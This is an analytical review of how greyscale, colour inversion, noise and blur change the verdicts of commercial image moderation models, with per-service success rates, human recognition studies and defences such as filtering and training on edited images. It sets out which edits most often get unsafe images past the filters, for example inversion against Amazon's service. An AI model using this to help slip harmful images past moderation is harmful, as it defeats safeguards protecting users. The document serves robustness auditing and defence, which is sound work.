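An edit that changes one system's verdict may not change another's, even within the same company. Nasery and colleagues also tried a search guided only by scores from OpenAI's public moderation model. The resulting pictures triggered refusals in 4.1% of cases at OpenAI's image editor, 0.7% at xAI's and none at Google's. The filter inside OpenAI's editor is separate from the public moderation model, so the two can give different verdicts.

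The refusal rates also include cases where an editor blocked its own output, not just verdicts on the uploaded picture. The rate for xAI's editor shifted noticeably between early and mid-June 2026, which the team thinks may reflect unannounced updates.

Nasery and colleagues argue that false flags are easier to cause than missed ones, because companies would rather refuse a harmless request than produce a harmful image. Their results can't confirm this, since they didn't try to cause missed flags on the same systems with the same limits. If they are right, a platform that lowers its threshold to catch more edited images would also make it easier for someone to get another person's harmless photograph blocked.

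## Does the minimum depend on the kind of harmful content?

The minimum probably depends on the kind of harmful content, but it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the content itself. Alecci and colleagues measured minimum intensity only on the pornographic images from LSPD. For violence, self-harm and memes, they report only attack success rates against OpenAI's model. These rates differ widely between collections, but so does the share of images the model flagged before the attacks, which alone could explain much of the gap.

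### Results by collection and category

The one-shot transformations provide the only exact rates for all three collections. The numbers of images in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

| Edit | LSPD (912 flagged) | UnsafeBench (704 flagged) | Hateful Memes (1,337 flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 4.17% (38) | 16.34% (115) | 13.61% (182) |
| Colour inversion | 8.11% (74) | 34.66% (244) | 21.47% (287) |
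| Reordered colour channels | 1.32% (12) | 16.90% (119) | 14.14% (189) |

Greyscale and inversion changed about four times as large a share of verdicts on UnsafeBench as on LSPD, and reordering the colour channels changed nearly thirteen times as large a share. These gaps are too large to be due to chance.

The adjustable edits are more informative about minimum intensity, although the audit presents those results only in charts. Under strict similarity floors, the edits succeeded often on the memes, moderately often on UnsafeBench, and rarely on LSPD, where the success rate rose sharply as the floor dropped. If an edit succeeds under a strict floor, the image's ε* can't be higher than the intensity the floor allowed, so many memes probably had a low minimum.

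But the same MS-SSIM floor allows different edit intensities on different pictures. Noise lowers MS-SSIM quickly on smooth skin and slowly on high-contrast detail such as a printed caption, so the audit may have used stronger noise on the memes than on the pornography. The bias would be reversed for blur, with stronger blur on the pornography.

Within UnsafeBench, verdicts changed most often for self-harm images, followed by sexual content. Violence had the lowest rate under most floors. These rates are averages over all the transformations tested, so one or two edits with a very large effect on self-harm images could have put that category first.

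Such rankings can depend on the edit. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that cats were the most vulnerable class in CIFAR-10's tiny pictures under optimised perturbations, but that another class was the most vulnerable under most natural corruptions, such as frost and pixelation. Under Gaussian noise, one class kept an unusually high accuracy, but the network also wrongly assigned many noisy pictures of other things to that class. If noise tends to raise violence scores in general, violent images could keep their flags for a similar reason. A tester could check this by adding noise to harmless pictures and counting how many the model flags as violent.

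### The score-margin explanation

An image can keep its unsafe verdict for longer because its score started further above the threshold or because the score falls more slowly. If the score falls steadily as the edit gets stronger, the minimum intensity is roughly

$$\varepsilon^*\approx\frac{s_0-t}{r}$$

where s₀ is the score of the unedited image, t is the threshold and r is the fall in score per unit of intensity. With a threshold of 0.5 and a fall of 0.9 per unit, an image that scores 0.95 changes at an intensity of 0.5, while one that scores 0.60 changes at 0.11. Content that a model flags with low confidence should therefore change sooner, even if the edit affects all content equally.

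How fast the score falls matters just as much. If the score of 0.95 fell at 4.5 per unit, that image's verdict would change at 0.1, slightly before the verdict for the image that started at 0.60.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested whether the score margin predicts the smallest optimised change that alters an object classifier's output. For most of the models, ranking images by margin gave nearly the same order as ranking them by smallest change, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86, where 1 means identical order. The correlation was much weaker for two models. All of the models had been trained to resist optimised perturbations, and it isn't known whether commercial moderation models have been.

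Blur and noise also move an image in different directions than an optimised change does. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) shows that images at the same distance from a decision boundary can differ in how well they withstand natural variation. Their robustness depends on the shape of the boundary and on whether the variation tends to move them towards it or along it.

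In the study by Qu and colleagues, images whose verdicts changed had lower starting confidence, which fits the formula's numerator. The study also found evidence for the denominator, r. For one classifier, NSFW_Detector, real and AI-generated images had similar median confidence, but the verdicts on AI-generated images were easier to change. Optimised perturbations held to the same limit increased the classifier's error more on those images, which corresponds to a higher r.

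A constant r is only an approximation. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, NudeNet's average confidence fell by 0.09 over the first 0.05 of Gaussian noise, 0.17 over the next 0.05 and 0.26 over the 0.05 after that. At the initial rate, the average would have reached 0.5 at a noise level of 0.15, but it did so just above 0.10.

Extra margin therefore adds less resistance to noise than the formula implies. For an image that followed NudeNet's average, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 would nearly quadruple the margin, but the image would withstand only 2.6 times as much noise.

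### Could confidence alone explain the gaps?

OpenAI's model flagged 91.2% of the LSPD images, 23.4% of the UnsafeBench subset and 11.5% of the memes. Because it flagged nearly all the LSPD images, most of their scores are probably well above the threshold, while many of the flagged images in the other two collections may have only just crossed it.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that the model's raw scores follow a bell curve of the same width in every collection, and that an edit lowers every score by the same amount, Δ, measured in standard deviations. If the model flags a share p of a collection, the expected success rate is

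$$\mathrm{ASR}=1-\frac{1-\Phi(z_p+\Delta)}{p},\qquad z_p=\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The LSPD results give Δ for each edit. For greyscale, it is 0.21 standard deviations. Applying the same Δ to the other two collections gives these expected rates:

| Edit | UnsafeBench, expected | UnsafeBench, observed | Memes, expected | Memes, observed |
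|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 25% | 16% | 31% | 14% |
| Colour inversion | 41% | 35% | 49% | 21% |
| Reordered colour channels | 9% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

A difference in confidence could produce gaps as large as most of those in the audit, even if each edit affected all kinds of content equally. The expected gaps for greyscale and inversion are larger than the observed ones.

The calculation also wrongly predicts that every edit will change meme verdicts more often than UnsafeBench verdicts, when each edit changed them less often. Reordering the colour channels changed almost twice as many UnsafeBench verdicts as predicted. Scores may fall at different rates in different collections, or the assumption about the bell curve may be wrong. For example, a collection with a few extremely violent pictures among thousands of harmless ones would have few flags but high scores on the flagged images.

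The scores themselves would settle this. OpenAI's model returns them with every verdict, so the auditors could compare the three collections directly.

### The problem with Hateful Memes

Alecci and colleagues chose Hateful Memes to test content that a system can judge only by reading the words in an image and relating them to the picture. They conclude that simple edits affect these memes as well as purely visual content. The success rates don't support a conclusion about hateful meaning, because OpenAI's model doesn't check images for hate.

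The auditors allowed for this in UnsafeBench by keeping only the sexual, violence and self-harm categories, but they used all of Hateful Memes. The model presumably flagged each of the 1,337 memes for one of those three kinds of content. If it flagged a meme because the photograph shows a weapon, and noise removes the flag, the result is evidence about how well the model recognises weapons, not hateful jokes. The flagged memes may not be hateful, since the auditors didn't use the collection's own labels.

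Automated moderation struggles with visual hate more generally. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) compared moderation systems' verdicts with people's judgements of AI-generated images and found that the systems couldn't effectively flag images that promote hate speech.

The words in a meme could still affect its verdict. One of the self-harm categories for images covers a speaker's statements that they intend to harm themselves, which a still picture can hardly convey without writing. A caption about killing might also raise the violence score. A tester could check for these effects by comparing each flagged meme with a copy that has no caption. The model's response also lists a flag for each category, so the auditors could count how many memes it flagged for violence, sexual content and self-harm.

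### Why self-harm might come first

UnsafeBench contains harmless images as well as harmful ones, because Qu and colleagues searched for pictures with unsafe keywords and then labelled the results by hand. The balance differs greatly between the three categories that the audit used:

| Category | Images | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 994 | 185 (19%) | 809 |
| Violence | 960 | 406 (42%) | 554 |
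| Sexual | 1,054 | 683 (65%) | 371 |

These add up to 3,008 images, two fewer than the audit's count, and the annotators considered only 1,274 of them unsafe. OpenAI's model flagged 23.4% of all the images, but it could have caught as many as 55% of the unsafe ones, if every image it flagged was labelled unsafe.

The low number of unsafe self-harm images could by itself make that category look fragile. Suppose the model flags half of the images labelled unsafe and 5% of those labelled safe in every category. These rates are invented, but they would produce about 724 flags in total, close to the 704 in the audit. Images labelled safe would then make up 30% of the flagged self-harm images, 12% of the violent ones and 5% of the sexual ones. Flagged images labelled safe probably score just above the threshold, so a mild edit would change their verdicts.

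The model may also be worse at detecting self-harm, as other classifiers are. Qu and colleagues compared classifiers by F1 score, which accounts for both missed images and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The average was close to 0.8 for sexual content but below 0.6 for self-harm. A model that misses most images of some kind is unlikely to give very high scores to the few it catches, though poor detection doesn't prove that those scores were low. If the model in the invented example caught only 15% of the unsafe self-harm images instead of half, the share of safe-labelled images among those flagged for self-harm would rise from 30% to 59%.

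*Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) uses the term "robustness bias" for cases where one group of images lies significantly closer to a decision boundary than the rest. It treats this as separate from the usual measures of fairness, and gives the example of a face dataset in which images of one racial group were much closer to the boundary. Self-harm images may also lie closer to the boundary than other images, but the audit can't confirm this without scores.

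Low confidence doesn't explain why violence verdicts were more stable than sexual content verdicts in the audit. The invented example suggests that sexual content should be the most stable, and so does detection accuracy. GPT-4V, the most accurate model in UnsafeBench, had an F1 score of 0.85 for sexual content, 0.74 for violence and 0.59 for self-harm. Something other than accuracy must have kept the violence verdicts stable, such as larger visual cues or the general rise in violence scores suggested above.

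The categories also depend on whose policy defines them. UnsafeBench's definition of self-harm includes nail-biting and alcohol abuse, which another policy might well allow. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the paper on the open moderation model of that name, relabels the same three groups under its own policies and assesses the self-harm images under a policy on danger. Different labels could change the ranking even if the model stayed the same.

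### Which visual cues matter?

The moderation verdict may depend on different details for different kinds of harm, and each edit destroys some details and preserves others. Sexual content usually involves large areas of skin. Violence may show in blood, a weapon or the whole scene, while the evidence of self-harm may be a small injury or object in an otherwise ordinary photograph.

Skin colour seems to have little effect on OpenAI's verdicts on pornography. Greyscale removes all colour, and reordering the colour channels makes skin an unnatural colour, but each edit changed less than 5% of the LSPD verdicts. The model presumably relies more on shapes, which both edits preserve.

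Both edits also remove the red of blood. If the model relied on that red, greyscale and reordering should change a similar share of verdicts on violent images. The rates on UnsafeBench are almost equal, at 16.34% and 16.90%, but they cover all three categories together, and either edit could remove the flag from any image close to the threshold. The low average rate for violence also suggests that the model doesn't depend heavily on blood colour, though an average over many edits could hide such a dependence.

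The size of the content may also matter. Qu and colleagues made composites that repeat a picture several times at a reduced size, and found that three open classifiers generally became less accurate as the copies got smaller. The experiment used only 17 original pictures. It also changed the layout along with the size, so small details alone may not explain the errors.

Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, isolated the harmful detail more directly. They used an image editor to remove only what made a picture unsafe, such as blood, a weapon or an insulting gesture. Automatic checks rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest. The final collection has 1,510 pairs, each with one unsafe and one safe picture.

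General multimodal models did worse on these pairs than on ordinary images, even with a written policy to follow. GPT-4o caught 46.2% of the unsafe images in the ordinary collection and 39.2% in the pairs. The most common mistake was to call both pictures in a pair safe. One model also made more mistakes when its image encoder represented the two pictures similarly. So even unedited images can be hard to judge when the harm lies in one detail. Blur or noise would presumably make that detail harder to detect, but Helbling and colleagues didn't test those edits.

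### How to separate content from confidence

The simplest remedy is to compare images that start with the same score. Suppose an edit changes 40% of verdicts on low-scoring images and 5% on high-scoring ones, regardless of what they show. If 80% of the flagged self-harm images but only 20% of the violent ones have low scores, the edit will succeed on 33% of the self-harm images and 12% of the violent ones. Comparing the two categories separately at low and high scores would show no difference. Any gap that remained would have to come from how fast the scores fall.

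To do this, the tester needs to know the threshold, which OpenAI doesn't give in its guide. The responses contain both flags and scores, so the tester can estimate that each category's threshold lies between the highest unflagged score and the lowest flagged one. The tester should also group images by flagged category, because an image from the self-harm group may have been flagged for violence.

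Recording the score at every intensity would then show directly how fast it falls, whether the fall steepens (as it did for NudeNet), and whether the same category is the most fragile under every edit.

Pairs like those in *SafetyPairs* could reveal why the score falls. The tester would apply the same edit to both pictures and track the gap between their scores:

$$g(\varepsilon)=s(T_\varepsilon(x_{\text{unsafe}}))-s(T_\varepsilon(x_{\text{safe}}))$$

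If the gap between the two scores shrinks towards zero, the model can no longer detect the harmful detail. If both scores fall by the same amount, the edit has lowered scores in general, and the verdict has changed even though the model still detects the harmful detail.

The tester should resend the unedited picture to measure how much the score changes by chance. They should also send an unedited copy saved in the same format as the edited ones, in case the file format alone affects the score.

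UnsafeBench is probably too small for this design. In the invented example above, the model flags about 133 self-harm images. Dividing them into five score bands would leave about 27 in each, so a 50% success rate in one band would have a margin of error of 19 percentage points. About 400 flagged images per band would reduce the margin to 5 points.

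## Can people still recognise the harm, and do ordinary edits change verdicts too?

People can name objects in pictures so noisy that older image models get most of them wrong. Viewers may therefore still see the harm in an edited image that has lost its unsafe verdict. Nobody appears to have tested this on images whose moderation verdict changed. Ordinary edits can change verdicts too. In the 2026 audit, converting pornographic images to greyscale rarely changed the verdict, but colour inversion changed 44% of Amazon's unsafe verdicts.

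### Noticing an edit

Viewers usually notice an edit long before it hides what the picture shows. The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change a person can detect. For a compressed picture, *Localization of Just Noticeable Difference for Image Compression* (2023) defines it as the lowest level of compression at which a viewer sees a difference from the original. At that level, the damage is typically visible in only a few parts of the image.

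Researchers measure whether an edit is visible by showing people an original and an edited copy and asking whether they can see a difference. In *Towards Top-Down Just Noticeable Difference Estimation of Natural Images* (2021), 60 participants viewed a fixed series of pairs for each picture, starting with obvious differences and stopping at the first pair that looked the same to them.

Binary search needs fewer comparisons. It suits finding the point at which people notice compression, because a person who sees a difference at one level will almost always see it at higher levels, whereas a moderation verdict can change back. *SUR-FeatNet* (2020) describes an earlier study that used binary search on 50 JPEG pictures, with 150 participants and 30 for each picture. People could tell apart only five to seven levels of compression. JPEG software typically offers about a hundred quality settings,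 so most neighbouring settings must look identical.

Some viewers notice an edit sooner than others. *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score and Just Noticeable Difference?* (2026), a study of compressed video, combines individual thresholds into a "satisfied user ratio", which is the share of viewers who can't yet see a difference:

$$\mathrm{SUR}(\varepsilon)=P(J>\varepsilon)$$

Here J is a randomly chosen viewer's just-noticeable difference. The formula has the same form as the survival curve for verdicts, so a tester could plot both on one chart to see whether verdicts start to change before viewers notice the edits.

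None of these studies tested the audit's noise or blur, so their thresholds don't apply to those edits. For a moderation system, recognition also matters more than noticing. Let R(x) be the strongest intensity at which people can still tell what is harmful in image x. The share of flagged images on which the filter really fails is then

$$\frac{\#\{x:\varepsilon^*(x)\le R(x)\}}{\#\{x:f(x)=\text{unsafe}\}}$$

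As an invented example, suppose the verdicts on two images both first change at a noise intensity of 0.4. People can recognise a couple having sex in the first image up to 0.7, but can recognise a small cut on an arm in the second only up to 0.3. The filter has failed only on the first image, even though the minimum intensity that changes the verdict (ε*) is the same for both. The audit measured ε* but not the maximum intensity at which people can still recognise the harm (R).

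### Recognising objects under noise and blur

The most detailed figures for human recognition come from experiments with everyday objects. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, showed people each photograph for 200 milliseconds and then a patch of noise, which limits how much further the brain can process the picture. Participants had 1.5 seconds to choose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

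Five people each completed 1,280 trials of the noise test. The researchers added uniform noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount up to a maximum called the width, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At a width of 0.1, people's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.1%. Accuracy fell much further for three neural networks that were well known at the time, from 89.9% to 44.0% for VGG-16, from 81.7% to 34.0% for GoogLeNet, and from 70.0% to 19.3% for AlexNet.

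The team also looked for the noise widths at which people and networks were about equally accurate:

| Accuracy | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 46% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| About 17% | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

People could therefore cope with noise three to six times as wide as the networks could.

These widths can be converted to PSNR, which allows a rough comparison with earlier tests of commercial services. Uniform noise of width w has a mean squared error of w²/3, so

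$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{3}{w^2}$$

A noise width of 0.1 gives a PSNR of 24.8 dB, but the noise was harder to see through than that figure suggests. In the expanded version of the study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) explain that they converted pictures to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. At that contrast, a width of 0.1 is as strong relative to the picture as a width of 0.33 at full contrast, which gives a PSNR of about 14 dB.

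Hosseini and colleagues found that Google's labels changed completely at an average noise level of 11.5 to 14.5 dB, and they judged the objects still easy to recognise. Tests with people make that judgement more credible. If recognition depends mainly on how strong the noise is relative to the picture, people can name about three-quarters of objects at 14 dB after a brief glance. However, those tests used different pictures and a different type of noise.

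The human figures probably understate how well people recognise images when browsing a website, where they can look for as long as they like. Some errors were also fairly minor. Even with undamaged colour photographs, participants chose "dog" for 11.7% of the cats, but a person who makes that mistake has still recognised an animal. Recognising nudity may need less detail than telling a cat from a dog, though recognising a small injury could need much more.

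The 2018 study covered twelve kinds of edit in nearly 83,000 trials, mostly with five or six participants per experiment. People did much better than the networks under uniform noise and blur. The two did about equally well on greyscale pictures and pictures with inverted colours. In the 2017 experiment, greyscale lowered human accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant with only three participants.

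Neither study tested people on impulse noise, the edit for which the audit gives exact success rates at a minimum similarity. Geirhos and colleagues expected people to perform similarly under impulse noise and uniform noise, but based this on informal comparisons.

At a noise width of 0.35, the networks also gave most pictures a single label, while people continued to spread their answers across the categories. AlexNet labelled 92% of all pictures "bottle", GoogLeNet labelled 86% "bottle", and VGG-16 labelled 62.5% "dog". A moderation model with a similar bias might return the same verdict for almost any very noisy picture. In the audit, Gaussian noise eventually changed all 912 of OpenAI's unsafe verdicts, which is consistent with a bias towards "safe" but also with the pictures having turned into static.

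### Newer models still have trouble with poor images

The networks in those experiments are much older than today's commercial services, so the gap between people and machines may have changed. It still exists, at least for fine detail. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, studied photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. Their examples include packages that sighted people can recognise but that vision-language models have difficulty identifying because the picture is blurred, rotated or badly framed. However, identifying a particular brand of soup is harder than detecting nudity, so this gap may be larger than the one in moderation.

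*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests three open models at seven levels of Gaussian blur. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur. Guessing would give about 50%. Averaged over all the question sets, the strongest blur lowered accuracy by 12.4 percentage points for one model and by 22.8 and 28.4 for the other two.

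Many of the models' answers stayed the same at every level of blur, even when the outlines of objects were indistinguishable. Those answers can't have depended on the detail that the blur removed. The models may have relied on the general layout of the picture, or on which answer is usually correct for such questions.

In the audit, more than a tenth of OpenAI's unsafe verdicts did not change at any tested strength of blur. This doesn't prove that the harm was still visible, though these verdicts may look like the service's best results. A few large shapes might have kept the score above the threshold in a picture that no person could make out.

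No published experiment appears to have directly compared how people and current moderation models judge the same harmful images at the same levels of noise and blur.

### Moderators who judged blurred and greyscale images

The closest studies to this comparison are about protecting moderators from disturbing images. In *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) asked how little of an image a reviewer needs to see to correctly identify it as objectionable. They proposed blurring images and letting reviewers reveal parts when necessary.

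*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) tested the idea with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The study used 180 images, a mix of photographs and synthetic images such as cartoons, divided equally between sexual content, graphic violence and safe content. Each worker classified nine images. The design called for five workers per image, or 900 judgements for each version of the interface.

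One group saw the images without blur, and two groups saw them with a fixed Gaussian blur of 7 or 14 (the filter's standard deviation, in pixels). Three more groups started with the stronger blur but could reduce it. The table compares each group's accuracy with that of the group that saw no blur:

| Display | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed blur of 7 | −11.5 points |
| Fixed blur of 14 | −26.9 points |
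| Blur of 14, with a slider to adjust it | −4.5 points |
| Blur of 14, click to reveal a small area | −1.6 points |
| Blur of 14, hover to reveal a small area | +0.4 points |

Das and colleagues found that only the two losses under fixed blur were statistically significant. They present the accuracies only in a chart, but the size of the losses means accuracy was at most 88.5% under the medium blur and 73.1% under the strong one. It was probably well above chance in both cases. Guessing among the three main categories would be right a third of the time, so accuracy under the strong blur would have fallen to that level only if workers had classified just 60% of the clear images correctly. This seems unlikely, since the researchers had removed ambiguous or poor-quality images.

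These losses don't measure how many harmful images the workers would have let through, because a worker who mistook violence for sexual content was counted as wrong but would still have caught a harmful image. But if the strong blur caused errors only on the harmful images, which made up two-thirds of the set, accuracy on those images fell by about 40 points.

The number of workers is also uncertain. The plan was for 100 per interface, but the percentages in the study's wellbeing survey correspond to groups of about 30 to 38. If the accuracy figures come from the same small groups, they are less precise than they would be with 100 workers per interface.

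The interactive displays restored most or all of the lost accuracy, so a quick look at a few small areas was often enough to classify an image. This helps a reviewer only when the platform added the blur, because the reviewer has no clear version to reveal if the uploader blurred the image.

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) reports an earlier trial in a live review system. It measured review quality, handling time and reviewers' emotions before and after introducing greyscale or blur. According to Das and colleagues, the reviewers were Google moderators. They felt better with greyscale and still flagged the most violent and extreme images effectively.

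Blur was less successful. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan report that a full blur could be challenging for reviewers, and Das and colleagues report that it irritated them. *HateBuffer* (2025) later summarised both edits as improving reviewers' emotions without harming their performance, which therefore seems too favourable to blur.

The trial can't show exactly how well people recognise harm in an edited picture, because reviewers could switch greyscale images back to colour and hover over blurred ones to see the original. The researchers did scale the blur to each image's height instead of fixing it in pixels, so small images didn't lose far more detail than large ones.

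Alecci and colleagues say that people can still recognise images after fixed edits such as greyscale and colour inversion, but they report no human test of this. The moderator trial and the object experiments support the claim for greyscale. Inversion is also unlikely to hide most sexual content, since people and actions are usually easy to make out in film negatives.

For noise and blur, the claim still needs testing on the images whose verdicts changed. Researchers could show people each copy at the lowest intensity that changed its verdict and ask what kind of harm, if any, it contains, mixing in safe images to detect guessing. They would have to limit people's exposure to harmful images, as the 2020 study did by requiring workers to hold a qualification for adult content and letting each complete only one set of nine images.

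### Do ordinary edits change verdicts?

Someone who turns a photograph black and white probably isn't thinking about moderation at all. The audit's one-shot transformations are the best evidence on such edits. These are the success rates on the pornographic images from LSPD, with the number of images calculated from the percentages:

| Edit | Amazon (962 flagged) | Google (985 flagged) | OpenAI (912 flagged) |
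|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% (17) | 1.12% (11) | 4.17% (38) |
| Colour inversion | 43.97% (423) | 6.29% (62) | 8.11% (74) |
| Reordered colour channels | 3.12% (30) | 0.81% (8) | 1.32% (12) |

Greyscale, the most common of these edits in everyday use, changed very few verdicts. An explicit photograph would almost always stay flagged in black and white on all three services, although greyscale changed OpenAI's verdicts more often on UnsafeBench and the memes. Some of the changes behind the lowest rates, such as Google's eight under reordered channels, may be random, since Alecci and colleagues don't report sending the unedited images twice.

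Amazon's result for inversion differs sharply from the rest of the table. Rekognition was nearly as stable as Google's service under greyscale, so the loss of natural colour alone can't explain the failure. Inversion also makes light areas dark, which moves shadows and highlights to unnatural places. Amazon may have trained its model on few inverted images, but it discloses too little about the model to confirm this.

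The ranking of the services therefore depends on the edit. OpenAI's model did worst under greyscale, while Amazon's did worst under the other two edits. A customer who compared the services only on greyscale would have missed Amazon's weakness under inversion.

The audit didn't cover compression, resizing or photo filters, although these are probably more common than anything in the table. Phones and messaging apps compress pictures automatically, and many platforms resize them on upload. *MIRAGE* showed that false flags can survive heavy compression and a 50% reduction in image size, but it used images optimised to trigger flags, so its result doesn't show how often compression removes the flag from an ordinary harmful photograph.

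Compression should be easy to add to a future audit. People can distinguish only a handful of levels of JPEG compression, so a tester could try one setting from each. If verdicts changed under compression too slight to see, users could get different decisions on copies that look identical to them.

### A changed verdict is weak evidence of intent

A moderation service judges the pixels, whatever the uploader's reason for editing them. If two people convert similar pictures to greyscale, one for style and the other to avoid detection, the edit is equally likely to change the verdict for both:

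$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{edit, evasion})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{edit, ordinary use})}=1$$

The changed verdict is therefore no further evidence of intent beyond the edit itself. Suppose people upload 1,000 explicit greyscale pictures for ordinary reasons and 10 to avoid detection, and OpenAI's model would have flagged all the colour originals. At the audit's rate of 4.17%, about 42 of the first group and 0.4 of the second would pass. Ordinary users would account for 99% of both the greyscale uploads and those that pass.

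The ratio can rise above 1 if someone submits many versions of a picture and keeps the one that passes. The platform can then see the series of attempts in the account's history, and that series is the evidence of intent. A single edited upload doesn't provide this evidence, and the platform normally can't tell that the verdict changed because it doesn't have the original.

Noise and blur are just as ambiguous. Cameras produce noise in dim light, and people blur faces to protect privacy. The photographs that Garg and colleagues studied were blurred, rotated or badly framed because the people who took them couldn't easily check the result. A platform that treated poor image quality as a sign of evasion would wrongly suspect blind and low-vision users more often than others.

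A platform can still send a poor-quality image for another check without accusing anyone. Evidence that a picture is harmful can justify removing it, but punishing the account for evasion requires evidence of the owner's intent.

### Where similarity scores fail

Greyscale and inversion also show how far a similarity score can differ from what people see. A negative reverses every brightness value, so a patch keeps its contrast but has its light and dark areas swapped. If s is the patch's standard deviation, its covariance with the negative is −s², and the contrast-structure term of SSIM becomes

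$$\frac{-2s^2+C_2}{2s^2+C_2}$$

For a textured patch with s = 40, this is −3141.5/3258.5, or about −0.96, which is close to the lowest possible score. For a smooth patch with s = 5, it is about 0.08. SSIM drops because the pixel values on either side of each outline have swapped, but the outlines have not moved, so neither score means that a viewer could no longer recognise the picture.

MS-SSIM has a further problem because it raises the term at each scale to a fractional power, such as 0.0448, and a negative number raised to such a power is not a real number. The software has to work around this, for example by replacing negative terms with zero. A similarity floor of 0.6 would then reject almost any inverted photograph, even though inversion changed 423 of Amazon's verdicts. The audit counted these changes only because Alecci and colleagues applied no floor to the one-shot transformations.

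Greyscale causes the opposite error. If the software converts both images to greyscale before scoring them, using the same conversion as the edit, they become identical and score exactly 1, even though anyone comparing a colourful photograph with its black-and-white copy would see the difference at once.

So an edit with a perfect score can be obvious, and an edit with one of the worst scores can leave the content clear. The score is more useful for comparing different strengths of the same noise or blur, where a lower score usually means more damage. To compare unlike edits, a tester needs to ask people separately whether they can see a difference and what the picture shows.

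### Content that people can read but models miss

Some harmful content gets past moderation without being an edited copy of anything. Alecci and colleagues cite research on altered typography and on "visual smuggling", in which people can read a message that a moderation model fails to detect. A picture may contain such a message when it is first made.

Minimum intensity can't describe such a case, because there may be no earlier version that the service flagged. ε* is then undefined, and PSNR and MS-SSIM have no original for comparison. Even when there is an earlier version, the size of the change matters little. Replacing a harmless caption with a threat may alter only a few pixels, while a completely redrawn picture can carry the same threat as before. To test for this weakness, researchers have to ask people what message they see and check whether the service flags the image.

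## Can services raise the minimum without flagging more harmless images?

Services can probably raise the minimum amount of noise needed to change a verdict without flagging more harmless images. Small experiments suggest that a service could get more stable verdicts, with little loss of accuracy, by cleaning up images before classifying them or by training its model on edited images. But those experiments used object labels and everyday categories, and none counted false flags on a moderation service. Lowering the threshold for flagging also raises the minimum, but it nearly always flags more harmless images.

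A service can raise the minimum by lowering its threshold or by making scores fall more slowly as an edit gets stronger. Lowering the threshold brings every image closer to being flagged, including harmless ones. Making scores fall more slowly needn't do this, because it only changes how the model responds to edits.

### Filtering out noise

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and noise breaks that pattern. A median filter restores it by replacing each pixel's value with the middle value in the small patch around it. Suppose eight of the nine values in a grey patch are 120 and noise has changed the ninth to 255. The median is still 120, while the average would rise to 135.

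The filter fails at a pixel when noise turns more than half of the window black or more than half of it white. If the window has nine values and noise affects each independently, the filter fails for about one value in 2,800 at 14.25% impulse noise, the average level that defeated Google's labelling service in 2017. At 50% noise, it fails for one in ten. Filtering should therefore raise the minimum intensity for impulse noise considerably, but not without limit.

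Hosseini and colleagues filtered their noisy photographs and portraits, using a weighted-average filter for impulse noise and a low-pass filter (a kind of blur) for Gaussian noise. Google's service then gave mostly the same output as for the originals. For the gazelle picture with 10% noise, the filter raised the PSNR from somewhere between 13 and 16 dB to 33 dB, and the service returned all eight original labels, each within one percentage point of its original confidence.

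They also wanted to preserve accuracy on clean images, but they report no results for clean images that went through the filter. This gap is serious because filtering also edits the image. In the 2026 audit, box blur and Gaussian blur changed 86% and 89% of OpenAI's unsafe verdicts at some strength, so a service that smooths every upload could miss some unsafe images it now flags.

The risk grows with the strength of the filter. For Gaussian noise, Goodman and Wei got the best results from a smoothing window 29 pixels wide, an eighth of the width of their pictures. That much smoothing would probably leave a cat recognizable but might blur away a small injury.

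### Training on edited images

Goodman and Wei couldn't retrain the commercial services, so they trained a model of their own to recognise four animals: tench, goldfish, white sharks and cats. Their defence had two parts. They rotated, cropped, flipped, filtered and greyscaled pictures during training, and they filtered or greyscaled pictures again before classification. The table gives the share of edited pictures that the model labelled correctly:

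| Edit | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 60% | 80% |
| Impulse noise | 50% | 95% |
| Rotation | 70% | 80% |
| Colour removal | 40% | 80% |
| Blending with another picture | 25% | 40% |

Filtering accounted for much of the gain against noise but had no effect on rotation, where the improvement came from training. Neither filtering nor training helped much against blending, which spreads another picture's detail over the whole image instead of leaving isolated specks that a filter can remove.

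Training on edited pictures lowered accuracy on clean ones from 99.5% to 98.5%, which Goodman and Wei consider acceptable. With only 200 test pictures, the difference is two extra mistakes, which could easily be chance. But the test was also far too small to rule out one more mistake per hundred harmless images, which in a moderation model would mean 10,000 more false flags per million.

### Does adversarial training pay off?

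In adversarial training, a model also trains on images with optimised perturbations, so that it learns to give a perturbed copy the same answer as the original. In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) examined whether this training still helps when the attacker's data and model differ from the defender's. Two of them later worked on the 2026 audit, which drew on this line of research for its ordinary edits.

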